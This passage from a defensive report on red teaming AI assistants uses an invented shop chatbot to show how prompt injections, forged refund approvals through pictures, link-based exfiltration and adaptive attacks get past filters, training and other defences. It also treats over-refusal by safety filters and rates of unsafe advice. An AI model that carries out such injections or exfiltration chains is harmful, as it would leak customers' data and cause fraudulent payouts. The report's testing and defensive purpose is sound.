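In the opposing view, as Sinha and colleagues summarise it, AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own institutions, including separate centres for reporting flaws and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them. Supporters fear that the rules of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while the field is changing so fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do, because an attacker sees only one system.

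That reply works for the stolen order but not for the kettle advice, which involves no attacker. Sinha and colleagues include harms to users' mental health among the risks, and they advise security teams to consult psychologists and other specialists. A team could do so and still overlook the kettle advice, because someone imitating an attacker wouldn't ask 40 polite questions about cracks. A merged team would have to imitate ordinary customers too.

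Part of the dispute is about the term "red teaming". CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider attacks by prompt closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* describes cyber red teaming as relatively mature and well understood, and the AI version as fuzzier. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues also question what the term means in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, but their paper isn't independent support for the Carnegie Mellon position, because the two share three authors.

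Making AI red teaming part of cybersecurity would only partly answer the complaint that it focuses too narrowly on models. Majumdar and colleagues want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity's experience with testing and reporting, but they warn that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. They also think cybersecurity itself has reduced red teaming to an adversarial exercise on finished products. They would extend red teaming to seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, a red team might ask the shop whether a language model needs to issue refunds at all. By the time an ordinary penetration test begins, the shop has usually built the refund tool and may be reluctant to give it up.

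### What red teamers reported about their work

The merger debate is mostly about how testing should work, while *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines how it works in practice. The study is based on interviews with 17 people in China who carried out, managed or studied red teaming of generative AI. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The study can therefore show what happens in some organisations but not how common it is, especially outside China.

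The participants disagreed about what red teaming was. Those at firms that test other companies' systems described it as imitating hackers to find technical flaws, while employees of technology companies put more emphasis on how systems and users respond. Several people both attacked a system and recommended repairs, jobs that security teams traditionally divide between a red team and a blue team of defenders. Combining them probably saves time, but it also means some testers assess repairs they recommended themselves.

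Few participants used research on real users to decide which harms to look for, and testing often took place just before release. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was meant to protect, the answers ranged from people who easily believe misinformation to teenagers to the customers of one shopping site. At a social media company, four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only those, so they could easily miss a harmful comment that contained none of the keywords. Most of the red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on existing ones, which they thought unsuited to their work.

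One tester at a contracting firm said his team had got a system to produce false reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining details. Managers at first thought the reports might attract attention to the product on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. If managers can end a test because the attacks are working, its final report will probably make the product look safer than it is.

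## Repairing and disclosing what the tests find

The tester's two findings about the shop need different kinds of repair. To fix the order lookup, the developers only need to add the missing condition to its query, which protects every order. They can then turn the tester's attack into a regression test, which runs automatically after every change to the code. The test logs in as one fictitious customer, sends the tool another customer's order number, and fails if any row comes back. If a developer later deletes the condition by mistake, the test will catch it.

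To stop the assistant from reassuring customers about cracked kettles, the shop can reword the assistant's instructions, or the provider can train the model further. Unlike correcting a query, these changes only affect how likely a bad reply is, so the developers have to measure the result. The tester found 9 bad replies in 200. Finding 4 in a repeat of the test after the change would look like a large improvement, but a gap at least that big would occur by chance about one time in four even if the change had no effect.

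Such a change can also alter other behaviour unintentionally. An assistant trained to warn about cracks may start warning customers about harmless scratches. In the study of duplicate injections, one agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks after its safety training as before. A regression test for a model therefore needs harmless questions as well as risky ones, many runs of each, and an agreed failure rate.

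Ordinary code changes can still fix many flaws in AI products. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes one that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before it ran one of nine built-in tasks, but never checked whether the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's email. Checking that the click was real would fix this flaw whatever model the assistant used.

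### Filters and training

A filter is a separate program that inspects text on its way into or out of the model. Most filters for prompt injection are small language models trained on examples of both attacks and ordinary text. The filter gives each product review a score, and the application withholds the review if the score passes a threshold. Filters are easy to add because the main model stays the same. But a stricter threshold also blocks more honest text, since an honest review may well contain an instruction, such as telling buyers to descale the kettle before first use.

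Some developers add markers or reminders to the context instead. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both add little overhead, but they work only if the model follows the marker or reminder.

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. They show it conversations in which a web page contradicts the user, or the user contradicts the developer, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. Only 2% of attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a research system trained to resist injections. The test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat while attackers hide instructions in the data.

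### When attackers adapt to the defence

Low rates like that one usually come from tests with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a batch of attempts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to success, and uses the scores to produce the next batch. The search version uses a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts, while the reinforcement learning version also updates the attacking model's weights during the attack. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

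| Defence | Method | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Markers or repetition in the context | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | Search | 96% |
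| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request, to compare tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The remaining defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a text can distract a model from repeating a secret phrase. The attackers got past it in every case. The rows in the table come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

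Many successful injections were hard for the filters to detect because they contained nothing obviously malicious. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the user's task required. A filter that processes only the text has no way to check whether a company really has such a procedure.

These tests favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their search attack received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary one would. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence against unsophisticated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and human attackers succeeded in all of them, although the human result combines the efforts of a large group.

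The researchers drew a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks failed and only training that kept searching for new attacks made models robust. OpenAI applies much the same idea with its attacker model, GPT-Red, and the best models of 2026 resist injection far better than those of 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded.

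That result is much better than any in the table, but it is unclear how far the attackers could adapt. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, the lack of a successful attack would be compatible with about 4% of such scenarios being vulnerable. Willison would like independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious package if a project's own documentation told the agent to run it before the tests.

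### CaMeL: separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, is built on the assumption that some injections will fool a model, so it limits what those injections can change. A planner model receives the user's request and selects which tools to call, without access to untrusted text. A separate reader model processes that text and cannot call tools.

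If the shop used CaMeL, a customer's question about limescale would go to the planner, which would write a short program:

```
page = get_product_page("kettle")
advice = ask_reader("Find the cleaning advice", page)
reply(advice)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The reader would process the hostile review and its fake recall notice only after the plan is fixed, and the plan contains no refund. The review can change only the text stored as `advice`.

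Willison proposed the two models in 2023, but on their own they leave a gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the notes of a meeting. An attacker who can write in those notes can't add a step to the plan, but can make the model that reads them return a different address. The assistant then follows the right plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

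CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so an address taken from the notes counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that people have written as code. Such a policy might allow email to known addresses and require the interpreter to ask the user about any other.

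Papers disagree about how much this reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues reran CaMeL without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In another 22, the policies allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner might do better on these. The policies blocked most of the other 26. The test didn't include an unprotected agent, so it's unclear how many of the 97 tasks the model would have completed without CaMeL.

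*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a rerun with attacks. Every attack failed when the policies were on, but usefulness collapsed. With the policies off, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one category. Against those attacks, the policies evidently provided the protection, and separating the two models added little.

In two other trials without policies, an attack got past the separation itself. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained. Labels can't resolve such a case, because the user has authorised the file without knowing what is in it. The paper notes that four systems of this type had trouble with mostly the same few cases.

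CaMeL also takes more work to run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers must document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner has to write code to handle that output before seeing any of it. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time task. Somebody must also write and update the policies. For agents that control a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports token use 1.88 times that of an unprotected agent. Extra checks by several models raised this to 6.57 times, but an attack through the pixels of an image still evaded them.

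CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their program turns the plan into a map of all the paths it could take, then tests rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A rule for the shop could be

AG(call_refund ⇒ confirmation_called),

which means that on every path, at every step, a refund call requires an earlier call to the confirmation tool. If some path breaks the rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. In a simulated security operations centre, this caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the gap was expected. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, are known only when the plan runs, and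 CaMeL still has to check those.

CaMeL suits a personal assistant better than the shop because it treats the user's request as trusted, and the shop's customers may be attackers. If a customer asks for every address on this week's orders, the planner may write a plan to fetch them, so the shop still needs its fixed query. Even with CaMeL, the review could also put dangerous cleaning advice into the reply without breaking any policy on refunds.

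### Permissions enforced outside the model

The shop's agent does not need to be able to do everything a customer might ask. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The fixed query limits the agent in this way for orders. A gate, which is a program between the agent and its tools, can enforce other limits by refusing certain actions whatever the model writes.

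The gate has to check individual actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar weakness in confining the agent to an isolated environment. If the environment allows outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send data out in a plausible message.

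*The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate that allowed payments only to six approved account numbers in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Attack success fell from 4.3% to 0.5%, or three of 576 attempts, while the share of completed tasks fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. Some of that loss came from blocking legitimate payments, such as when a user wanted to pay a new landlord and refund a friend, and neither recipient was on the list. All three successful attacks changed the user's password, which a list of payees cannot prevent. An audit also found 11 attacks that the benchmark's checks had missed, so the published attack success rates may be somewhat too low.

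A more elaborate design also keeps private data away from the model. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, give the example of an agent that forwards an invoice for approval. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary. When the agent proposes to send the invoice to a manager, the gateway adds the identity of the user and computes a code from the complete request r and a secret key k:

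h = HMAC(k, r).

Any change to the request produces a different code. A policy program approves or refuses the request with that code. Another program, the only one that can send email, computes the code again and checks that the approval is recent and unused. If the agent changed the recipient after the approval, the codes differ and the program doesn't send the email.

The table gives their results with GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model.

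| Measure | Unprotected | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 31.48% | 0.64% |
| Successful attacks, Agent Security Bench | 91.65% | 0% |
| Leaks under attack, AgentLeak | 93.95% | 3.23% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 70.10% | 60.82% |

Ma and Schmid tested their own system, so others need to confirm these figures. Ma and Schmid also acknowledge that the summaries release some private information by design, that an overly coarse policy may permit the wrong action, and that the protection fails if an attacker takes over the gateway.

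*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its gate separately from the model's own resistance to injection by inserting the malicious tool call directly, as if an injection had already succeeded, and checking whether the gate stopped it. The paper reports that the gate reduced usefulness in interactive tasks by 8.6 percentage points. Together with the figures above, this suggests that an agent with such a gate typically completes 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 tasks on this benchmark.

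An attack success rate near zero is stronger evidence of security for a gate than for a filter. An attacker can get past a filter by finding new wording, but needs a harmful action that the gate permits to get past a correctly built gate. Attackers tend to need several tries, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early warning.

Chu sorted threats by the component under attack and how long they take to unfold, and found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations. Documented attacks exist for three of the seven. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

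Many designs rely on a person to approve whatever the gate can't decide. Anthropic tested how well this works on 1,053 paid participants who were using Claude Code. Partway through each session, one of the permission requests was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company has a product to promote, but the low refusal rate is plausible because most participants had probably been approving requests for some time. A customer who confirms a single refund may read more carefully.

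### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer can also reduce the risk by changing which powers the assistant combines. EchoLeak was possible because the assistant had access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names this combination and argues that the only safe course is to avoid it. Vendors usually stop the assistant from sending data out, because that limits the product least.

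Anthropic had limited which addresses Claude's web tool could open, so that an injected instruction could not make it visit an address with stolen data in it. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and it could follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a website could offer one link for each letter of the alphabet and have Claude spell out private information by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links, and a regression test can check that repair. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, also restricts outgoing requests, but injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

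Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers actions as well as leaks. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act alone. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to.

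The shop assistant has all three, since it reads reviews, looks up orders and issues refunds. It also meets Willison's conditions if the customer's browser loads images from addresses in the replies, as Copilot's page did. The shop could change the design in several ways.

| Change | What it prevents | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Give visitors without an account only product pages | Leaks of orders and false refunds | Dangerous advice or abuse copied from a review |
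| Keep reviews and suppliers' text out of sessions about orders | Instructions from outsiders in those sessions | A customer's own false claims |
| Require confirmation of each refund on a separate page | Refunds that the customer did not request | Careless or dishonest confirmation, misleading replies |

The second change does not fully satisfy Meta's rule, because the shop cannot trust the customer's own messages. The fixed query partly makes up for this by limiting private data to the customer's own orders. The shop would also need to block outside images in replies, which none of the three changes does.

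The trifecta does not cover the kettle refund, because no data leaves. Meta's rule does, but Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that it misses another risk: untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things can cause harm even without access to private data. For example, if the assistant for anonymous visitors could reserve stock, a hostile review might lead it to reserve every kettle in the warehouse.

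Meta warns that the rule does not prevent misinformation or help when users confirm without reading. A design can also satisfy the rule on paper but depend on a check that nobody has tested. Meta's Instagram support assistant, for example, needed a reliable check under the rule, but by Meta's account that check was missing from the code.

### Repairing harmful output

Limits on tools do little to prevent bad advice, because the reply itself causes the harm. Developers usually start with refusal training. They collect harmful requests, write or select the replies they would prefer, and train the model to make those replies more likely. The preferred reply can also be safe advice, such as clearly telling someone who asks about a cracked kettle to stop using it. Developers also add a classifier, a filter trained to recognise harmful content, which can block a request before it reaches the model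 or a reply before it reaches the user.

Both methods did badly in the adaptive tests, although the filters in those tests were screening for injections. GPT-6 Astra's higher refusal rate on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks suggests that training has improved since then, but that set is weak evidence about attacks OpenAI has not collected.

Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate requests. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages a month and 50 of them are attempts to get abusive text. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 45 attempts and block about 1,000 legitimate messages, such as a question about how to kill the bacteria in an old kettle. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm the filter prevents. A provider might accept it for questions about biological weapons, but the shop would probably lose more from refused customers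 than from a few screenshots of abusive text.

Wrongful refusals are easy to miss because attack tests don't measure them, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on those tests. The shop should keep a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and test the model on them before and after every repair.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, which they call break-fix cycles. Testers attack the model, developers train it on what the testers found, and the testers attack the new version. Microsoft used this method for its Phi-3 models. Because developers train against known attacks, testers need to withhold some test questions from them and look for new techniques each time. Testers also need to repeat the test when the provider releases a new model, because a newer model can be more vulnerable than the one it replaces. Claude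 Fable 5.1, for example, gave way to a single persuasive message more often than Fable 5 had.

For the kettle advice, the fixed safety message that the tester recommended is an easier repair. Its wording won't vary, but the software still has to detect when a customer mentions damage. A list of words such as "crack" and "broken" would miss a message saying there is a thin line down the side.

### Reporting flaws to vendors

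The usual procedure for reporting a security flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. The vendor or another authorised organisation may also assign a CVE record.

Flaws that involve a model can have such records. GitLab's prompt injection flaw has one, and so does EchoLeak, although Microsoft repaired it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Both flaws allowed an outsider to break the confidentiality of data in a named product. A jailbreak that only produces abusive text fits the system badly, because it may not break any security property, it may work on several companies' models, and nobody can be certain that a later version fixes it.

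Bounty programmes exclude some of these flaws. Anthropic paid nothing for Paul's report, saying it had already found the problem internally. In November 2025, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues in Antigravity, its programming tool, so reports of them earned no reward while the company worked on a fix. Another researcher reported a leak through images and said Google had classified it as intended behaviour. Willison mentions all three cases, which are too few to show what most programmes accept.

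Without such exclusions, a company might pay hundreds of times for rewordings of one weakness. But they also discourage people from reporting new ways to exploit that weakness, even though the company may be able to block them. It would make more sense to pay for each new route to data or to a tool, whatever wording the finder used.

Security engineers have dealt with unpatchable flaws before. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain that affect how quickly later operations run. Spectre attacks measure these timing differences to read data that the attacker should not have access to. Removing prediction would make processors much slower, so manufacturers block particular attacks, make others harder and rely on further layers of protection.

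Sinha and colleagues propose to treat unpatchable AI flaws in the same way. The general weakness would resemble a CWE entry, and each way of exploiting it in a particular system would be a separate vulnerability, like a CVE record. A tester who found that a hostile review could trigger refunds would report the missing confirmation to the shop, which can fix it. The tester would send the provider a different report, with the general technique, the model version, the number of attempts and the success rate.

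The comparison has limits. A Spectre attack exploits a known mechanism, so an engineer can often explain why a countermeasure works. A model's provider may be able to show only that an attack now succeeds less often. Spectre's discoverers also had relatively few processor manufacturers to warn, while an injection technique may work against thousands of applications whose developers the finder doesn't know. Sinha and colleagues expect such reports to take longer and involve more parties, especially for open models. The developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a detailed publication could help attackers for as long as anyone uses them.

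Some researchers want separate reporting centres for AI flaws. A security team might reject a report about the kettle advice because no attacker was involved. Reports about models also depend on success rates and judges, which the usual forms have no fields for. A separate centre could set its own rules for evidence and for harmful examples that nobody should publish.

Sinha and colleagues would instead extend the existing system. They argue that secure components can form a vulnerable system, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. This is a strong argument for keeping reports together. In Paul's attack, the model followed a hostile instruction and the web tool followed a link. A centre that handled only models might have asked for more training, although the effective repair was in the tool.

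The existing system could probably take in most AI flaws if its forms had fields for success rates and model versions, and if its coordinators could consult specialists on harm. Failures that involve no attacker, such as the kettle advice, would still need a way to reach the people responsible for product safety.

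## Running one test that covers both software and model

Suppose the shop has fixed its order lookup and blocked pictures from other websites in the assistant's replies. It has also limited refunds, so the assistant can pay out up to £50 immediately, but a member of staff must approve anything larger on the support page. The shop then hires a web security tester and a model tester to test the whole system as one team. The test and all its figures are invented.

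Published advice on planning such a test starts with what an attack could harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues work back from an impact to the ways an attacker could cause it, although they describe a finding in the opposite order, by system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. Allahbakhsh and colleagues begin with the system's objectives. They then map the model behaviour that affects those objectives, find where an attacker can influence it, define failure, run scenarios and report the evidence. Neither scheme has a separate step for scanning ordinary software, so the shop's team adds one before it probes the model.

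### Impacts and permissions

Bullwinkel and colleagues choose which impacts to test for by looking at what a system can do and where people use it. A team that starts with a list of known attacks might instead spend time on ones that do little harm. The same model can do much more harm when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with a short story. A model's abilities also determine which attacks are worth testing. For example, instructions encoded in Base64 probably aren't worth testing on a small model that can't decode them.

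The team and the shop's managers settle on three impacts: a stranger sees a customer's orders, the shop refunds goods that a customer keeps, or a customer gets hurt by following the assistant's advice. For each impact, they write a rule that a tester can check. For refunds, no payment above £50 may leave the shop unless a member of staff has decided to approve it. Sinha and colleagues also recommend estimating at this stage what each part of the system is worth and how likely it is to be attacked. The managers expect dishonest customers to target refunds first, so half of the testing time goes to refunds.

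The team then lists whose text reaches each component and what the component can do.

| Component | Whose text reaches it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The model's | Read the logged-in customer's orders |
| Product page tool | Reviewers' and suppliers' | Add text to the context |
| Refund tool | The model's | Pay up to £50 or put a larger refund in the queue |
| Customer's chat window | The model's | Display text and pictures from the shop's website |
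| Support page | Customers' and the model's | Approve a refund of any size for logged-in staff |

The last row needs the most attention because a model that can pay out at most £50 writes text that appears on a page where staff can approve any amount.

### Actors and rules of engagement

The testers will play three people: a dishonest customer who has an account and wants money, a rival supplier who can post reviews but never uses the chat, and an honest customer with a damaged kettle. The team will write down what each person can reach, because a weakness open to every customer is far more urgent than one that requires a staff password.

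An ordinary authorisation lists the servers and accounts that testers may attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want it to cover behaviour too, such as whether testers may inject prompts, change documents the model retrieves or trigger tool calls. Without that permission, a team could test the web server thoroughly without ever posting a hostile review. The shop permits hostile reviews, false claims in the chat and attempts to obtain dangerous advice. It doesn't allow the team to deceive real staff, so a tester plays the staff member.

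The team works on a copy of the shop with fictitious customers, its own product pages and a payment service that moves no money. The copy uses the same model version, instructions and filters as the real shop, since the results might not apply to the real shop otherwise. The model still runs on the provider's servers, so the shop gets the provider's permission and sets a limit of 5,000 messages. The testers must stop and call a named manager if a real customer's data appears or if the copy contacts any address outside an agreed list.

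The rules also protect the testers. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to limit testers' exposure to disturbing output and to offer them support afterwards. This matters less for a kettle shop's chatbot than for one that people turn to in distress, but trying to elicit abuse from any shop's chatbot can produce unpleasant output.

### Scanning the software and probing the model

The web tester runs an automated scan, then tests the suspicious parts by hand. Anyone can download the program file behind the support page, and it contains the format of the web address that approves a refund. This looks minor because the address works only for logged-in staff.

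The approval address also acts on an ordinary page request, the kind a browser sends to load a picture. An attacker could put a picture on another website, give the approval address as its source, and wait for a staff member to visit. The visitor's browser would then send the approval without their knowledge, an attack called cross-site request forgery. The tester tries this and fails, because the shop has told browsers to send the staff login only with requests from the shop's own pages. Placing the picture in a customer's chat message also fails, because the support page displays those messages as plain text. The tester gives the weakness a low rating.

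Meanwhile, the model tester sends 50 new descriptions of damaged kettles. The assistant gives the fixed safety message for 47 of them. The other three describe a crack as a line or a mark, and the assistant says all three kettles should be fine. The tester also notices that the assistant sometimes adds a picture to its reply if a customer supplies the picture's address. The shop has blocked pictures from other websites, so no data can leave this way, and the tester records this as a harmless oddity.

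### Joining the weaknesses

For every finding, the team writes down what an attacker needs in order to use it and what the attacker gains. It then looks for a gain on one tester's list that meets a need on the other's. The forged approval needs a picture on one of the shop's own pages. The assistant can supply one, because the support page displays its replies with their formatting so that staff see what the customer saw. This suggests the following chain:

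1. The dishonest customer asks for a £180 refund on a coffee machine that she plans to keep. The assistant puts the refund in the queue and tells her its number.
2. She asks the assistant to include a picture in its next reply. The address she gives is the approval address with her refund number in it.
3. Her own browser tries to load the picture, but nothing happens because she isn't logged in as staff.
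4. She complains and asks for a person. When a member of staff opens the conversation, the browser requests the picture and sends the staff login with it. The shop's server approves the refund.

The staff member sees only a broken picture. The restriction on the staff login doesn't help, because the request comes from the shop's own page. The block on outside pictures doesn't help either, because the approval address is on the shop's own website.

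The web tester would probably have missed this chain because they had tried pictures only on outside websites and in customers' messages, where they fail. The model tester had seen the picture in the reply, but a judge looking for harmful text would have passed that reply. Finding the chain required someone who knew both that the model could write the picture and that a more powerful page would display it.

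### Repeatability, the report and the retest

The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances of its steps, each measured in cases where the earlier steps succeeded:

P(chain) = P(picture) × P(handover | picture) × P(approval | picture and handover).

In 40 fresh conversations, the assistant includes the picture in 14. It hands 12 of those 14 over to a person, and all 12 refunds go through. The overall success rate is 14/40 × 12/14 × 12/12, or 30%. In a separate test with ordinary complaints, the assistant handed over every conversation. If the team had used that handover rate, it would have estimated 35% and missed that a strange request for a picture makes a handover less likely.

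With only 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. At the measured rate, an attacker who can try five times has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

The team then repeats the 40 conversations without the request for a picture, and no refund goes through. Next, it leaves the model out by writing the picture directly into a stored reply and opening the conversation as staff. The approval goes through 20 times out of 20, and that result doesn't depend on which model the shop uses.

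The report entry follows Microsoft's scheme, with added details from the minimum evidence that Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for.

| Item | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Test copy of the support assistant and support page, with the model version, instructions and settings recorded |
| Rule broken | No refund above £50 without a decision by a member of staff |
| Actor | A customer with an ordinary account |
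| Conditions | A refund is waiting, and a member of staff opens the conversation |
| Method | The customer gets the assistant to add a picture whose address approves the refund |
| Attempts and successes | 12 of 40 complete attempts, 20 of 20 with a stored reply, 0 of 40 without the picture |
| Weaknesses | A page request can approve a refund, the support page loads pictures in replies, and the address is public |
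| Impact | The customer keeps the goods and gets the full price back |
| Remedy | Accept approvals only from a submitted form with a fresh secret code, and stop loading pictures from replies on the support page |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against reporting only that someone fooled the model. Such a report would be especially unhelpful here, because the shop might send it to the provider and wait for a better model while the approval address on its own website stayed open.

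After the repair, the team repeats the test with the stored reply, and the attack should now fail every time. The team also runs the whole chain again with new wording and checks that staff can still approve genuine refunds. The shop passes even if the assistant still adds a picture to some replies, because the rule concerns the refund. If none of 40 complete attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the stored-reply test and the corrected code are better evidence. The shop can add the stored-reply test and the conversations to its regression tests.

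### Chains in real products

Microsoft's red team built a similar chain against one product it tested. The testers first used prompt injections in languages with little training data to learn which internal functions the application had. They then planted instructions in content that the application would read, and the model wrote a script that called those functions and sent out private user data. A tester who read only the model's replies might have stopped at the list of functions and called it a minor leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product or give a success rate, so the case shows that such chains exist but not how easy they are to build.

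*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at IBM in more detail. The target was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. An outsider who could only post a report could hide instructions in it, formatted so that the developer who asked the assistant to look at the report wouldn't see them. A filter limited which commands the assistant could run, but it allowed some that could start others. The environment where the commands ran was meant to be isolated, but it could connect to outside servers and access stored copies of other customers' code.

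The developers had treated a person's request as consent to everything the assistant did next. The hidden text showed that such consent offers little protection when the person can't see the instructions. Access to the source code sped up the testers' work, although Eykholt and colleagues think a determined outsider could have worked out much the same. The testers got far, but they were working in an isolated copy of the product.

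In July 2026, the security company Rein Security published a five-stage exploit chain against a large retailer's shopping assistant. The main public account, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, relays the company's claims. The assistant's product comparison could fetch pages from outside websites, so the researchers could place instructions in the assistant's context. They found that the app's ordinary search field reached the assistant with weaker filtering than the chat window. They then obtained parts of the hidden instructions and details of the tools, and say they used these to run code on the assistant's servers. In the fifth stage, they found access keys for Google Maps in the app's traffic.

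The search field is the best argument for a combined test. A model tester who used only the chat window might have reported that the filter worked, while a web tester would have seen that another input led to the same model. The report warrants some caution, because Rein set out to show that filtering a model's input and output is not enough, and nobody can check the result independently while the retailer remains unnamed. Rein says it modified no production systems, so it is unclear how far it took the code execution. The map keys seem to be a separate finding, since anyone who inspected the app's traffic could have found them. Rein says it told the retailer about the flaws in March and that they were still there in July.

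### What the tools cover

Rein's researchers used Burp Suite, a common web-testing proxy that sits between the browser or app and the server so that the tester can read, change and resend each request. Two open-source tools do a comparable job for models. Nvidia's garak sends large collections of known attacks to a model or chat system and uses programs called detectors to look for signs of success in the replies. With Microsoft's PyRIT, testers can build their own tests from collections of prompts, converters that reword or encode them, strategies for attacks over several messages, and scorers that can judge images as well as text.

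| Tool | Covers well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Web-testing proxy | Missing access checks, forged requests, inputs hidden in an app | Traffic between the server and the model, and whether a reply is harmful |
| garak | Known attacks on a model, repeated after each change | The shop's own rules, and what a reply does on another page |
| PyRIT | Many variants of an attack, including long conversations | Flaws in web code, and harm that only a specialist would recognise |

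None of these tools would have reported the refund chain by itself. Once the testers had thought of it, PyRIT could have run the 40 conversations, and the proxy could have recorded the approval request leaving the staff member's browser. Automation is also the practical way to estimate how often a failure occurs, since testers may need to send the same complaint hundreds of times.

Bullwinkel and colleagues find model-based scoring good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They consider it less reliable in specialised subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, and have brought in experts to judge output that neither they nor a model could assess. Similarly, the shop needs someone who knows electrical appliances to decide whether a hairline crack is dangerous, because two web testers may share the same mistaken belief about kettles.

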